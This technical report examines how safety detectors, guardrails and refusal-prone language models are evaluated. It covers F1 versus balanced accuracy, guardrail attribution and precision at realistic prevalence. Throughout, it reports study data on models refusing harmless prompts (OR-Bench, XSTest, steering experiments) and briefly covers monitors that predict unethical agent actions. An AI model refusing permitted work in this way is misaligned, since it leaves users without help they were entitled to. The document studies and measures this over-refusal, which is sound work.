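A detector with no information also gets its best expected F1 by flagging everything. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this for a rule that flags a share q of cases regardless of their content. If a share p of cases is harmful, the rule's expected F1 is 2pq/(p + q), which rises with q until the rule flags everything. The paper also shows that if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1.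 If the best F1 is 0.8, the classifier should flag anything with at least a 40% chance of being harmful, and the threshold can never be higher than 50%. A developer who tunes a detector for F1 may therefore get one that flags more than a live service can tolerate, particularly if harmful cases are more common in the tuning data than in the service.

A constant baseline that always answers "unsafe" can outrank real models. In the R-Judge benchmark, models judge whether stored records of AI agents at work are safe or unsafe. Of its 571 records, 301 (52.7%) are unsafe, so the constant baseline has an F1 of 0.690. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran the benchmark on models released in 2024 and 2025. Five of the 21 models with valid output scored below the baseline, with F1 between 0.30 and 0.57.

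Wang and colleagues' published rates don't support their claim that all five of those models discriminate. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the five, has a balanced accuracy of 0.51, which on 571 records is well within sampling error of guessing.

The table below compares the constant rule with four of the models. The paper gives specificity and balanced accuracy for each, which we can use to calculate recall and estimate F1.

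| | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 96% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 14% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| o3-mini | 55% | 3% | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Llama 3.1 8B and o3-mini have almost the same F1, although Llama labels 96% of the safe records unsafe and o3-mini only 3%. Balanced accuracy clearly separates them and shows that Llama's verdicts carry almost no information about whether a record is safe. It doesn't settle which model is preferable, since o3-mini misses nearly half of the unsafe records.

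If R-Judge contained only its 301 unsafe records, ranking the 18 models with published rates by recall would put three Llama models at the top. Their false-positive rates of 96%, 89% and 72% are the three highest of the 18. The model with the lowest false-positive rate, o3-mini, would rank third from last.

### Whether high recall predicts false alarms

On R-Judge, models with higher recall also tend to raise more false alarms. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between recall and false-positive rate, calculated from the same rates, is about 0.7, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). If a relationship this strong held everywhere, an analyst could estimate the missing false-positive rate from recall.

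When a single detector's threshold is lowered, it flags every case it flagged before, plus some new ones, so recall and FPR can only rise or stay the same. Something similar happens when researchers make a chat model more inclined to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) did this by *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity at a chosen strength. As the strength rose, the model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths and closed at high ones, where the model approached the "always flag" rule.

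When a model is made to refuse more harmful prompts, the accompanying rise in harmless prompts refused varies. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) instructed several models to be safe as well as helpful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and about 55 on harmless ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10. Results also vary by training method. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares several methods on harmful requests and 500 ordinary ones. It reports that a method called R2D produced a high refusal rate on harmful requests, but often with many more refusals of ordinary ones. The paper's own method also produced a high refusal rate on harmful requests, with relatively few refusals of ordinary ones.

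Different detectors can lie on different curves, because one may be better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. We therefore need data to tell whether recall predicts false alarms across detectors. The best-known evidence that it does comes from OR-Bench, which contains 80,000 harmless prompts that sound risky, a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models rejected, and 600 harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on the hard subset and the harmful prompts. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, and they concluded that most models gain safety by over-refusing.

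That is a strong correlation, but it would still give poor estimates for individual models.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Hard harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 97.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.0% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 96.5% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 93.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 92.1% | 38.4% |

A 97% refusal rate on the harmful prompts does not show whether a model refused an eighth of the hard harmless ones or nearly two-thirds. GPT-4 Turbo may have had an advantage, since it was one of three models whose majority vote decided which prompts were harmless. But the January preview of GPT-4, which was not one of the three, differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo in the same way.

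The 0.89 figure may also be too high. In an illustrative calculation, Cui and colleagues estimate that 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote could still be harmful. They describe the assumptions as pessimistic, but 1.8% of 80,000 is about 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Any such errors would tend to be concentrated in the hard subset, because its prompts were selected for being rejected by strong models. The benchmark would then count correct refusals of harmful prompts as over-refusals.

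A later study using OR-Bench's prompts seems to contradict the original result. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful ones.

This overstates what their data show, because the result depends heavily on one model. Airavata 7B refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts, nearly four times as many as any other model, and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Without Airavata, the correlation between the published rates is about −0.4. With Airavata included, the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to one extreme model, is about −0.3. Both suggest that models that refuse more harmless prompts give somewhat fewer harmful answers.

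Two differences in measurement probably explain much of the remaining gap between the studies. Cui and colleagues counted refusals on both sets of prompts, so a general reluctance to answer raises both numbers directly. Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers, so a model could pass by giving a safe reply to a harmful prompt instead of refusing it. They also used two language models as judges. The judges' estimates of over-refusal agreed almost perfectly across models (a correlation of 0.99), but their estimates of harmful compliance agreed poorly (0.36). Such noise usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

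Some models in the study avoid the trade-off almost entirely. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1 7B refused even fewer harmless prompts (0.3%), but gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the harmful ones.

### An apparent trade-off that disappeared

Wang and colleagues looked for a similar relationship between two agent benchmarks. They compared each model's specificity on R-Judge with its safety score on AgentHarm, which is one minus the harm score. With 18 models, the rank correlation was +0.02, or almost no relationship. With only seven models, it was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off in which models that did less harm as agents more often flagged safe records as unsafe.

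Seven models were far too few to estimate the correlation reliably. By the usual approximation, a correlation of −0.64 from seven independent points has a 95% interval of roughly −0.94 to +0.25. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. The larger sample doesn't establish that the true correlation is zero either, since removing one developer's models at a time gave estimates from −0.22 to +0.39.

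The +0.02 correlation does not refute OR-Bench's 0.89, because the two numbers measure different relationships. In OR-Bench, the model's only job is to answer users, and the correlation is between its refusals of harmful prompts and its refusals of harmless prompts that began as rewrites of harmful ones. Wang and colleagues compared two jobs. Specificity on R-Judge measures how a model judges someone else's work, while AgentHarm measures how a model acts, and a model that tries to do harm and fails also scores well there. A model that is suspicious as a judge need not be cautious as an agent. The closer counterpart to OR-Bench's figure is the correlation of about 0.7 between recall and false alarms within R-Judge.

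A model's false-positive rate can also vary greatly between tasks. As a judge on R-Judge, o3-mini wrongly flagged 3% of safe records. Wang and colleagues separately gave the models harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, and o3-mini refused 30% of them. Across 17 models, over-refusal on XSTest had essentially no correlation with safety on AgentHarm (−0.01, after adjusting for general knowledge). This is weak evidence because nearly all the models refused 15% or less of the prompts, so their rates varied little.

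General ability does not reliably predict specificity either. Among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues examined, specificity on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but among 20 models the correlation was 0.16.

Recall gives only some information about the false-positive rate, even when both come from the same task. Across different tasks, it is uncertain whether higher recall goes with a higher or lower false-positive rate. A builder who needs that rate therefore has to measure it on harmless cases from the same task.

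### Whose refusals the test is counting

High recall can also come from a part of the system other than the one under test. Many chat services put a guardrail model in front of the main model, and the main model can also refuse requests that the guardrail lets through. A test that counts refusals from the whole system includes both models' refusals, but people often credit the total to the guardrail.

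Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the guardrail's refusals from the main model's. When a guardrail blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message without calling the main model, so an evaluator can count exact matches to that message as the guardrail's blocks. Refusals with different wording come from the main model. In one test, the guardrail blocked 28 of 100 harmful requests and the main model refused another 34, so the guardrail accounted for 28 of the 62 refusals, or 45%.

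That share depended on the information that reached the guardrail. It was 0% when the guardrail received none of the content, 41% to 45% when it read what a deployed guardrail would read, and 99% when the evaluation gave it information that a deployed guardrail would not have. Zhang and colleagues note that all three conditions would have the same description in a results table.

In the first condition, two text guardrails that received none of the content blocked 0 of 100 harmful inputs. That result alone could have meant that they were poor classifiers or that the inputs were unusually hard. They also blocked 0 of 200 harmless inputs, half of them ordinary and half chosen to be difficult, which made it easy to see that they never flagged anything in this condition. The results therefore don't measure their accuracy on content they could read, and better training on harmful examples would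 not have helped.

In one system, the guardrail did not receive the content, yet 91 of 100 responses were still judged to be refusals, all produced by the main model. A similar system whose guardrail received the content had 100 refusals, 99 of them produced by the guardrail. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would have concluded that the two guardrails were almost equally good.

When testing one component, it is therefore sensible to also run the system without it. This run is the component's "never flag" baseline, and it shows how often the system refuses anyway. A guardrail's share of refusals can't replace this comparison, because the guardrail may block many requests that the main model would have refused. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction and report separate comparisons with undefended models.

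When the same guardrails did receive the content, they distinguished harmful inputs from harmless ones, though not equally well. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful inputs, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. Zhang and colleagues report discrimination as the share of harmful inputs blocked minus the share of harmless inputs blocked, and the false-positive rates below follow from that difference.

| | Harmful inputs blocked | Difficult harmless inputs blocked | Ordinary harmless inputs blocked |
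|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81% | 10% | 1% |

WildGuard had perfect recall, well above the other models, but it also blocked 78% of the difficult harmless inputs. On those inputs, it behaved much more like a classifier that flags everything than its recall would suggest.

### What harmless prompts can do to a ranking

Adding harmless cases to a finished comparison shows how much a recall-only score affected the result. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) did this for methods of *model merging*, which combines several fine-tuned versions of a model into one. Each method sets a weight for each version, and SLIM uses the weights it predicts will give the best average score across instruction following, mathematics, coding, translation and safety.

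Both of the paper's safety benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, and the safety score is the percentage that the merged model refuses. A model that refused everything would score badly in the other four areas, but one that refused harmless requests only when they sound dangerous would lose few points, because such requests are rare in tests of mathematics or translation.

In an appendix, Jeong and colleagues ran the merged models from 11 methods on 940 harmless prompts. They then replaced the safety score with balanced accuracy, the average of the refusal rate on harmful prompts and the acceptance rate on harmless prompts, expressed as a percentage. They ranked the methods again on the average of all five areas.

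For merges of Gemma 2 9B, the methods in sixth and seventh place swapped, and the other nine kept their ranks. For merges of Llama 3.1 8B, only two of the 11 methods kept their ranks.

| Method (Llama 3.1 8B) | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 75.6% | 16.3% | 1 | 2 |
| SLIM, refitted on repeat measurements | 75.0% | 15.0% | 2 | 3 |
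| Evolutionary merging, 200 evaluations | 52.6% | 3.3% | 3 | 1 |
| Best of SLIM's 36 test points | 67.3% | 13.2% | 4 | 6 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 48.4% | 5.0% | 5 | 4 |
| Random test points with a fitted curve | 62.6% | 12.3% | 6 | 7 |
| Evolutionary merging, 36 evaluations | 47.2% | 2.8% | 7 | 5 |
| Best of 36 random merges | 46.3% | 8.7% | 8 | 9 |
| Evolutionary merging, 36 evaluations, weights sum to 1 | 43.4% | 6.4% | 9 | 8 |
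| MAP, 45 evaluations | 38.9% | 2.4% | 10 | 10 |
| MAP, 36 evaluations, weights sum to 1 | 45.0% | 12.2% | 11 | 11 |

All four methods that rose in rank refused less than 7% of the harmless prompts, and all five that fell refused more than 8%. SLIM had the highest refusal rate on both harmful and harmless prompts. It lost first place to evolutionary merging, which tries many merges and keeps improving on the best ones. Evolutionary merging used more than five times as many evaluations as SLIM. Among the methods limited to 36 evaluations, SLIM kept its rank on both Gemma and Llama, so the paper's claim about performance on a small budget still holds.

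Recall again only weakly predicted false alarms. With 36 evaluations each, evolutionary merging refused 47.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.8% of the harmless ones, while MAP refused 45.0% and 12.2%.

SLIM would have lost first place under the new formula even if neither it nor evolutionary merging had refused a single harmless prompt. The formula adds the harmless prompts, but it also halves the weight on harmful ones. SLIM's original lead came entirely from safety, since its average over the other four areas is 40.2, compared with 44.0 for evolutionary merging. With no harmless prompts refused, the new safety scores would be 87.8 for SLIM and 76.3 for evolutionary merging, and their overall averages would be 49.7 and 50.5.

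A fairer test of the effect of over-refusal keeps the full weight on harmful prompts and subtracts the percentage of harmless prompts refused. SLIM's safety score is then 75.6 − 16.3 = 59.3, and evolutionary merging's is 52.6 − 3.3 = 49.3. Their overall averages are 44.0 and 45.1, so SLIM still comes second, this time because it refuses more harmless prompts. Readers can do this calculation because Jeong and colleagues published both refusal rates for every method, which is more useful than any single combined score.

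## Estimating precision in use from recall, false alarms and base rates

A moderator who opens a flagged conversation wants to know how likely it is to be harmful. That likelihood is the detector's precision on live traffic, and it depends on the detector's recall, its false-positive rate, and how common harmful conversations are.

### Bayes' rule for flags

Suppose a service handles N messages, a share p of which are harmful. A detector with recall R and false-positive rate F flags pNR harmful messages and (1 − p)NF harmless ones. Precision is the harmful flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels out:

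precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

This is Bayes' rule applied to flags. For a detector with a recall of 90%, it gives the following precision.

| Prevalence (p) | F = 10% | F = 1% | F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

Most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it catches 90% of harmful messages and flags only 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, it flags 90 of those and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, which gives a precision of about 48%.

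The formula is easier to reason about as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × R / F

At a prevalence of 1% and an FPR of 1%, raising recall from 90% to 100% improves the odds that a flagged case is truly positive by a ninth, which takes precision from 47.6% to 50.3%. Keeping recall at 90% and cutting the FPR to 0.1% improves those odds tenfold and takes precision to 90.1%. Once recall is high, precision depends mostly on the FPR, which a benchmark with only positive cases can't measure. If only the prevalence of 1% and the recall of 90% are known, precision could be anything from 0.9% (if the FPR is 100%) to 100% (if the FPR is zero). Assuming that the detector does better than chance only raises the lower limit to 1%.

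We can also solve the formula for the FPR that a given precision requires. For at least half the flags to be right, F can't exceed pR / (1 − p), which is about 0.9% at a prevalence of 1% and 0.09% at a prevalence of 0.1%. So the FPR has to be roughly as low as the prevalence, or lower.

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both recall and the FPR, so it is best to report both at the same threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting safety classifiers reason before answering improved their overall accuracy. But at an FPR of 1%, one fine-tuned classifier had a recall of 40.0% without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. At a prevalence of 1%, its precision would be 29% without reasoning and 12% with it.

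Computer security researchers faced the same problem earlier, in intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, for a precision of about 2%. Recall affected precision much less. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, lowering recall from 100% to 70% reduced precision only from 66% to 58%.

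The *base-rate fallacy* in the title is the common mistake of ignoring prevalence when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson credits the idea behind the argument to earlier work by Matthews. Axelsson assumed the traffic figures, but compared the resulting requirement with published tests and found that several detectors had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high. The paper also cited research on power station and factory operators, which suggests that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

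### How rare the harmful cases are

Prevalence varies widely between kinds of harm, even within one service. In the WildChat logs that Yu and colleagues used, 0.05% of conversations concerned self-harm and 5.93% involved sexual content. Suppose a service wanted to flag every conversation in both categories and had a detector for each with 90% recall and a 1% FPR. Precision would be about 4% for self-harm and 85% for sexual content.

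Some of the most serious cases are about as rare as self-harm in WildChat. Platformer reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal intent, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate per user would flag about 1.1 million of these users and 8 million others, so its precision would be 12%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is done about flagged users. Showing a helpline number to 8 million people by mistake does little harm, but calling the police on them would do serious harm.

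Few safety benchmarks report precision at a realistic prevalence. Tuzhykov's *SITO* reports it at several assumed prevalences, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports it at one. *PreAct-Bench* gives a model the early steps of an agent's work and asks whether the agent will go on to do something unethical. It pairs each unethical sequence with an ethical one for the same task, but also calculates precision at a prevalence of 8%, its estimate of the share of malicious queries in real chatbot traffic. The paper acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often agents misbehave, and the real rate could be far lower.

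| | F1 on the benchmark | Recall | Precision at 8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 | 86% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 69% | 100% |

Gemma has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on the benchmark, where half the cases are positive. At 8% prevalence, about two-thirds of Gemma's flags would be wrong, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 14%. F1 at that prevalence would be about 0.50 for Gemma and 0.82 for GPT-5.4. No model in the paper reached both 75% recall and 70% precision, which the paper describes as lenient requirements.

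GPT-5.4's perfect precision does not show that it would be as precise on rarer kinds of harm. Even if it raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless cases, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, precision would be about 95% if 8% of cases were harmful, but only about 19% if 0.1% were.

### One detector on three pools

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how one detector's precision changed with prevalence. Their example comes from finance, so its rates don't carry over to AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies. The detector scanned the price of a stock-market future for sudden moves that might indicate an economic announcement, and official calendars showed which announcements were real. It was run on three pools of candidate dates.

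| Candidate dates | Number | Share with a real announcement | Recall | Non-events flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 90% | none to flag | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 200 | 82% | 68% | 11 of 36 | 91.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 66% | 487 of about 1,404 | 18.3% |

The detector was meant to flag only very large price moves, but its code compared two-minute moves with a measure of one-second volatility without rescaling. Huang and colleagues calculated that, with this error, random price movements would trigger the detector 36.1% of the time. In the third pool, it flagged about 35% of the non-events.

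The first pool couldn't show any of this, and neither can an all-positive benchmark, because the formula multiplies F by 1 − p, which is zero when every candidate is a real event.

Averaging the precision of the first two pools gives an estimate of 95.5% for the third, more than five times the measured 18.3%. Bayes' rule, with the third pool's prevalence and recall and the calculated FPR of 0.361, gives 17.7%.

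Huang and colleagues conclude that testing at high prevalence provides almost no evidence about the FPR, which is correct for the first pool but not the second. In the second pool, the detector flagged 11 of 36 non-events, or 31%, with a Wilson interval of 18% to 47%. Using that interval and the second pool's recall, we can predict a precision of 14% to 31% in the third pool. A few dozen harmless cases can therefore be enough to detect a very high FPR, provided that someone calculates it instead of looking only at the precision of 91%.

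### What unlabelled traffic adds

A service can count how often its detector flags something even if nobody has labelled the traffic. Let q be the share of traffic that it flags. Some of those flags are correct and the rest are false alarms, so

q = pR + (1 − p)F

The correct flags are the first term, which gives a second formula for precision:

precision = pR / q

The FPR no longer appears, because the flag rate already includes the false alarms. Suppose the detector flags 2% of traffic and has 90% recall.

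| Prevalence (p) | Implied FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.6% | 22.5% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 45% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 2.2% | 0% | 100% |

Prevalence can be at most q / R, or 2.2%, because above that the correct flags alone would make up more than 2% of traffic. The FPR can be at most 2%, as long as the detector flags at least 2% of harmful cases. The flag rate therefore rules out indiscriminate flagging, which the benchmark alone could not.

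The flag rate alone doesn't determine precision, which ranges from nearly 0% to 100% in the table. But if we also know that prevalence is 1%, the flag rate narrows the range from Bayes' rule, 0.9% to 100%, to a single estimate of 45%. The benchmark and the traffic count have to use the same detector version and threshold. If people can label a random sample of the flagged cases, measuring precision directly is simpler. The formula is most useful when they can't, for example because privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the messages.

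### When recall in use differs from recall on the benchmark

The calculation assumes that the detector's recall on real harmful traffic equals its recall on the benchmark. If its real recall is 60% instead of 90%, precision at 1% prevalence falls from 45% to 30%, and the upper limit on prevalence rises from 2.2% to 3.3%. For a fixed flag rate and prevalence, an error in recall causes the same proportional error in estimated precision.

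A gap of this size is realistic. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on two sets of safety violations. The model caught 85% of a curated set and 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools. Its false-positive rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. At a prevalence of 1%, precision would be 8.7% with the first pair of rates and 5.2% with the second. In the financial example, recall was 90% on the all-positive pool and 66% where real events were rare. If the benchmark is harder than real traffic, the formula underestimates precision instead.

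The flag rate can sometimes show that a recall figure is too high. Even if every flag is correct, recall can't exceed the flag rate divided by the base rate, q / p. If people label a random sample of traffic and find that 3% is harmful, a detector that flags 2% of traffic has a recall of at most 67%, whatever its score on a benchmark.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case. An automated check meant to catch the failures of an agent that takes food and drink orders flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. A language model had often recorded such problems, but nobody had connected its notes to the check, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The system's recall was therefore zero, even though the language model might have had good recall on a benchmark.

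The equation for q has four quantities. An analyst can measure q from the traffic and R from the benchmark, but needs either p or F from another source to calculate precision. Research on learning from positive and unlabelled data has mostly focused on estimating p, while a method from medical screening starts with F.

### Estimating prevalence from positive and unlabelled data

In *positive-unlabelled learning*, researchers train a classifier on known positives and unlabelled cases, some of which are also positive. Together, a benchmark of harmful cases and a log of ordinary traffic have this form.

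Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derived the formula pR / q and its companion for the false-positive rate:

F = (q − pR) / (1 − p)

They tested such corrections on 12 datasets whose true labels they knew but hid from the method. When they supplied the true prevalence, the corrected measures were very accurate. When an algorithm estimated the prevalence, the corrected measures were usually better than the uncorrected ones. One exception was a bank's records, where only 9.5% of the unlabelled cases were positive and the true area under the ROC curve was 0.884. The estimate of that area was off by 0.042 on average without correction, and by about 0.09 to 0.12 when corrected with the estimated prevalence. This is discouraging for safety work, where positives are often much rarer.

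Estimating p is hard because a benchmark doesn't show how many harmful cases the traffic contains. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, distinguish two ways to obtain positive and unlabelled data. In one, someone labels some of the positives in a single sample and leaves the rest of the sample unlabelled. In the other, the labelled positives and the unlabelled cases come from separate sources. They show how to estimate prevalence from the single sample, and cite a proof that doing so is impossible with separate sources without further assumptions.

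Their method for a single sample requires the labelled positives to be a random selection of all the positives. Suppose moderators have labelled 200 harmful messages in a log of 100,000. A developer trains a classifier to predict which messages have labels, and the average predicted probability for the labelled messages is 20%. This suggests that the moderators labelled about a fifth of the harmful messages, so the log contains about 1,000 and prevalence is about 1%. The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, and harmful messages must not look like harmless ones. If some do, the average probability will be too low and the estimated prevalence too high.

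A safety benchmark nearly always comes from a different source than the traffic. Its builder might write 100 harmful prompts or 10,000, so their number can't be used to estimate how common such prompts are in use. The prompts also tend to be unrepresentative. Bhat and Culotta (2017) had this problem in *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews*, when they used 2,010 official complaints about children's products to train a detector for dangerous products in Amazon reviews. Some products, such as cribs and diapers, were overrepresented in the complaints, so their first classifier treated "crib" and "pampers" as signs of danger and flagged harmless reviews.

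Separate sources still give an upper limit on prevalence. At any threshold, p can't exceed the flag rate divided by recall. If the detector flags 0.6% of traffic at a stricter threshold and has a recall of 40% there, prevalence is at most 1.5%, which is tighter than the earlier limit of 2.2%. Precision at the original threshold is then at most 67.5%. Choosing the stricter threshold on separate data is sensible, because the lowest of many noisy ratios tends to be too low.

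To turn the upper limit into an estimate, researchers often assume that some kinds of case occur only among the positives. If a phrase appears in 5% of scams and never in honest messages, and 0.05% of traffic contains it, then 1% of the traffic is scams. Jain and colleagues call this condition *irreducibility*, and explain that estimating prevalence is ill-posed without a constraint like it. The assumption is doubtful for many kinds of safety data. Novelists write threats, security researchers discuss malware, and fraud-prevention teams send each other examples of scams. If some of the matches are harmless, the estimate will be too high.

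An analyst who can't estimate prevalence can still calculate results for a range of plausible values. In *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) combine an assumed share of positives with a confidence interval for recall to get upper and lower bounds on the false-positive rate. They assume that the known positives are a random sample of all positives, so the bounds don't account for differences between benchmark cases and real ones.

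Suppose the 90% recall of the detector that flags 2% of traffic was measured on 100 cases, giving an interval of 83% to 94%. At a prevalence of 1%, the FPR is between 1.07% and 1.18%, and precision is between about 42% and 47%. If recall is exactly 90% but prevalence could be anything from 0.5% to 2%, precision is between 22.5% and 90%. Collecting thousands more harmful cases would therefore be wasteful without first getting a better estimate of prevalence.

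Claesen and colleagues show that evaluators who avoid the problem by treating all unlabelled traffic as harmless can choose the wrong model. Suppose prevalence is 1% and two detectors have the following rates.

| | Recall | Share of traffic flagged | True FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Detector B | 50% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

Detector B raises more false alarms than detector A, but detector A has the higher flag rate because it catches more of the harmful cases in the traffic. An evaluator who counts every flag as a false alarm would therefore wrongly conclude that detector B raises fewer.

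The prevalence also has to describe the pool in which the flags were counted. If moderators have already removed half the harmful posts from a platform where 1% of posts were harmful, the prevalence in the remaining posts is about 0.5%. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that methods can go wrong if they ignore this drop when the labelled positives are taken from the same sample as the unlabelled cases.

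### Estimating prevalence from the false-positive rate

If F is known instead of p, the equation for the flag rate gives

p = (q − F) / (R − F)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to correct the results of medical screening. Medical papers usually write it with specificity instead of the FPR. It is valid only if the recall and the FPR hold in the population under study and differ from each other. After estimating p, an analyst can calculate precision as pR / q.

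The estimator depends heavily on the false positive rate when positives are rare. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In an earlier validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and gave one false positive among 32 people without HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate would have been 5.7% if the validation study had found no false positives, and negative if it had found two.

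The same thing happens with the detector that flags 2% of traffic and has a recall of 90%.

| Assumed FPR | Estimated prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 100% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 51% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% | 25% |
| 1.9% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 2.1% | negative | none |

Suppose the developer tests the detector on about 9,000 harmless cases and finds an FPR of 1.5%. The 95% interval for the FPR is then roughly 1.25% to 1.75%, which still leaves precision anywhere between 13% and 38%. This shows that most of the flags are wrong, but it took a lot of harmless cases to establish. OpenAI has the same difficulty in estimating how many users are in distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the estimates because the events are so rare. For example, if a classifier with 90% recall flagged 0.15% of users,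 the true rate would be 0.17% if it never raised a false alarm, but 0.06% if its FPR were 0.1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen estimator to language models that grade other models' answers. People label a calibration set, which gives the grader's recall and specificity, and the formula uses these to correct the share of answers the grader marks as positive. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader barely distinguishes positives from negatives, because R − F is then close to zero and small errors in the other numbers change the corrected share a lot.

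Too few labels can also make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model as a grader to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For its film catalogue, the grader's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as its main results.

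Some analysts replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. This is reasonable if the estimate is only slightly negative and sampling error could explain it. But Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible estimate can also mean that the validation data don't represent the population under study. A developer who measures the FPR on harmless prompts that sound dangerous will probably get a much higher rate than on ordinary traffic. If the measured rate is 10% and the detector flags only 2% of traffic, the estimate will be negative, and setting it to zero would suggest, without good reason, that the traffic contains no harm.

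*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled cases for each of two systems to correct an automatic grader's results. The corrected difference between the systems had an interval of about −15 to +20 percentage points. The paper notes that labelling more cases would narrow this interval, but the correction would still assume that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the cases people labelled and the cases in the main comparison.

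## Adding cases that should not be flagged

A detector's precision in use depends on its false-positive rate, which a benchmark with only positive cases can't measure. The simplest remedy is to add *negative controls*, harmless cases that the detector should not flag. The kind of harmless case matters as much as the number, because a scam filter can ignore every message about dinner plans and still flag every genuine fraud warning from a bank.

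### What different harmless cases can show

| Negative control | Example for a scam filter | What the false-positive rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | A random sample of a day's messages | How many false alarms users and moderators will face |
| Unrelated easy case | A question about dinner on Sunday | Whether the filter flags nearly everything |
| Same-topic hard negative | A bank's genuine fraud warning | Whether the topic alone sets it off |
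| Minimal edit | A scam text without the request for money | Whether it responds to the harmful element or to the words around it |

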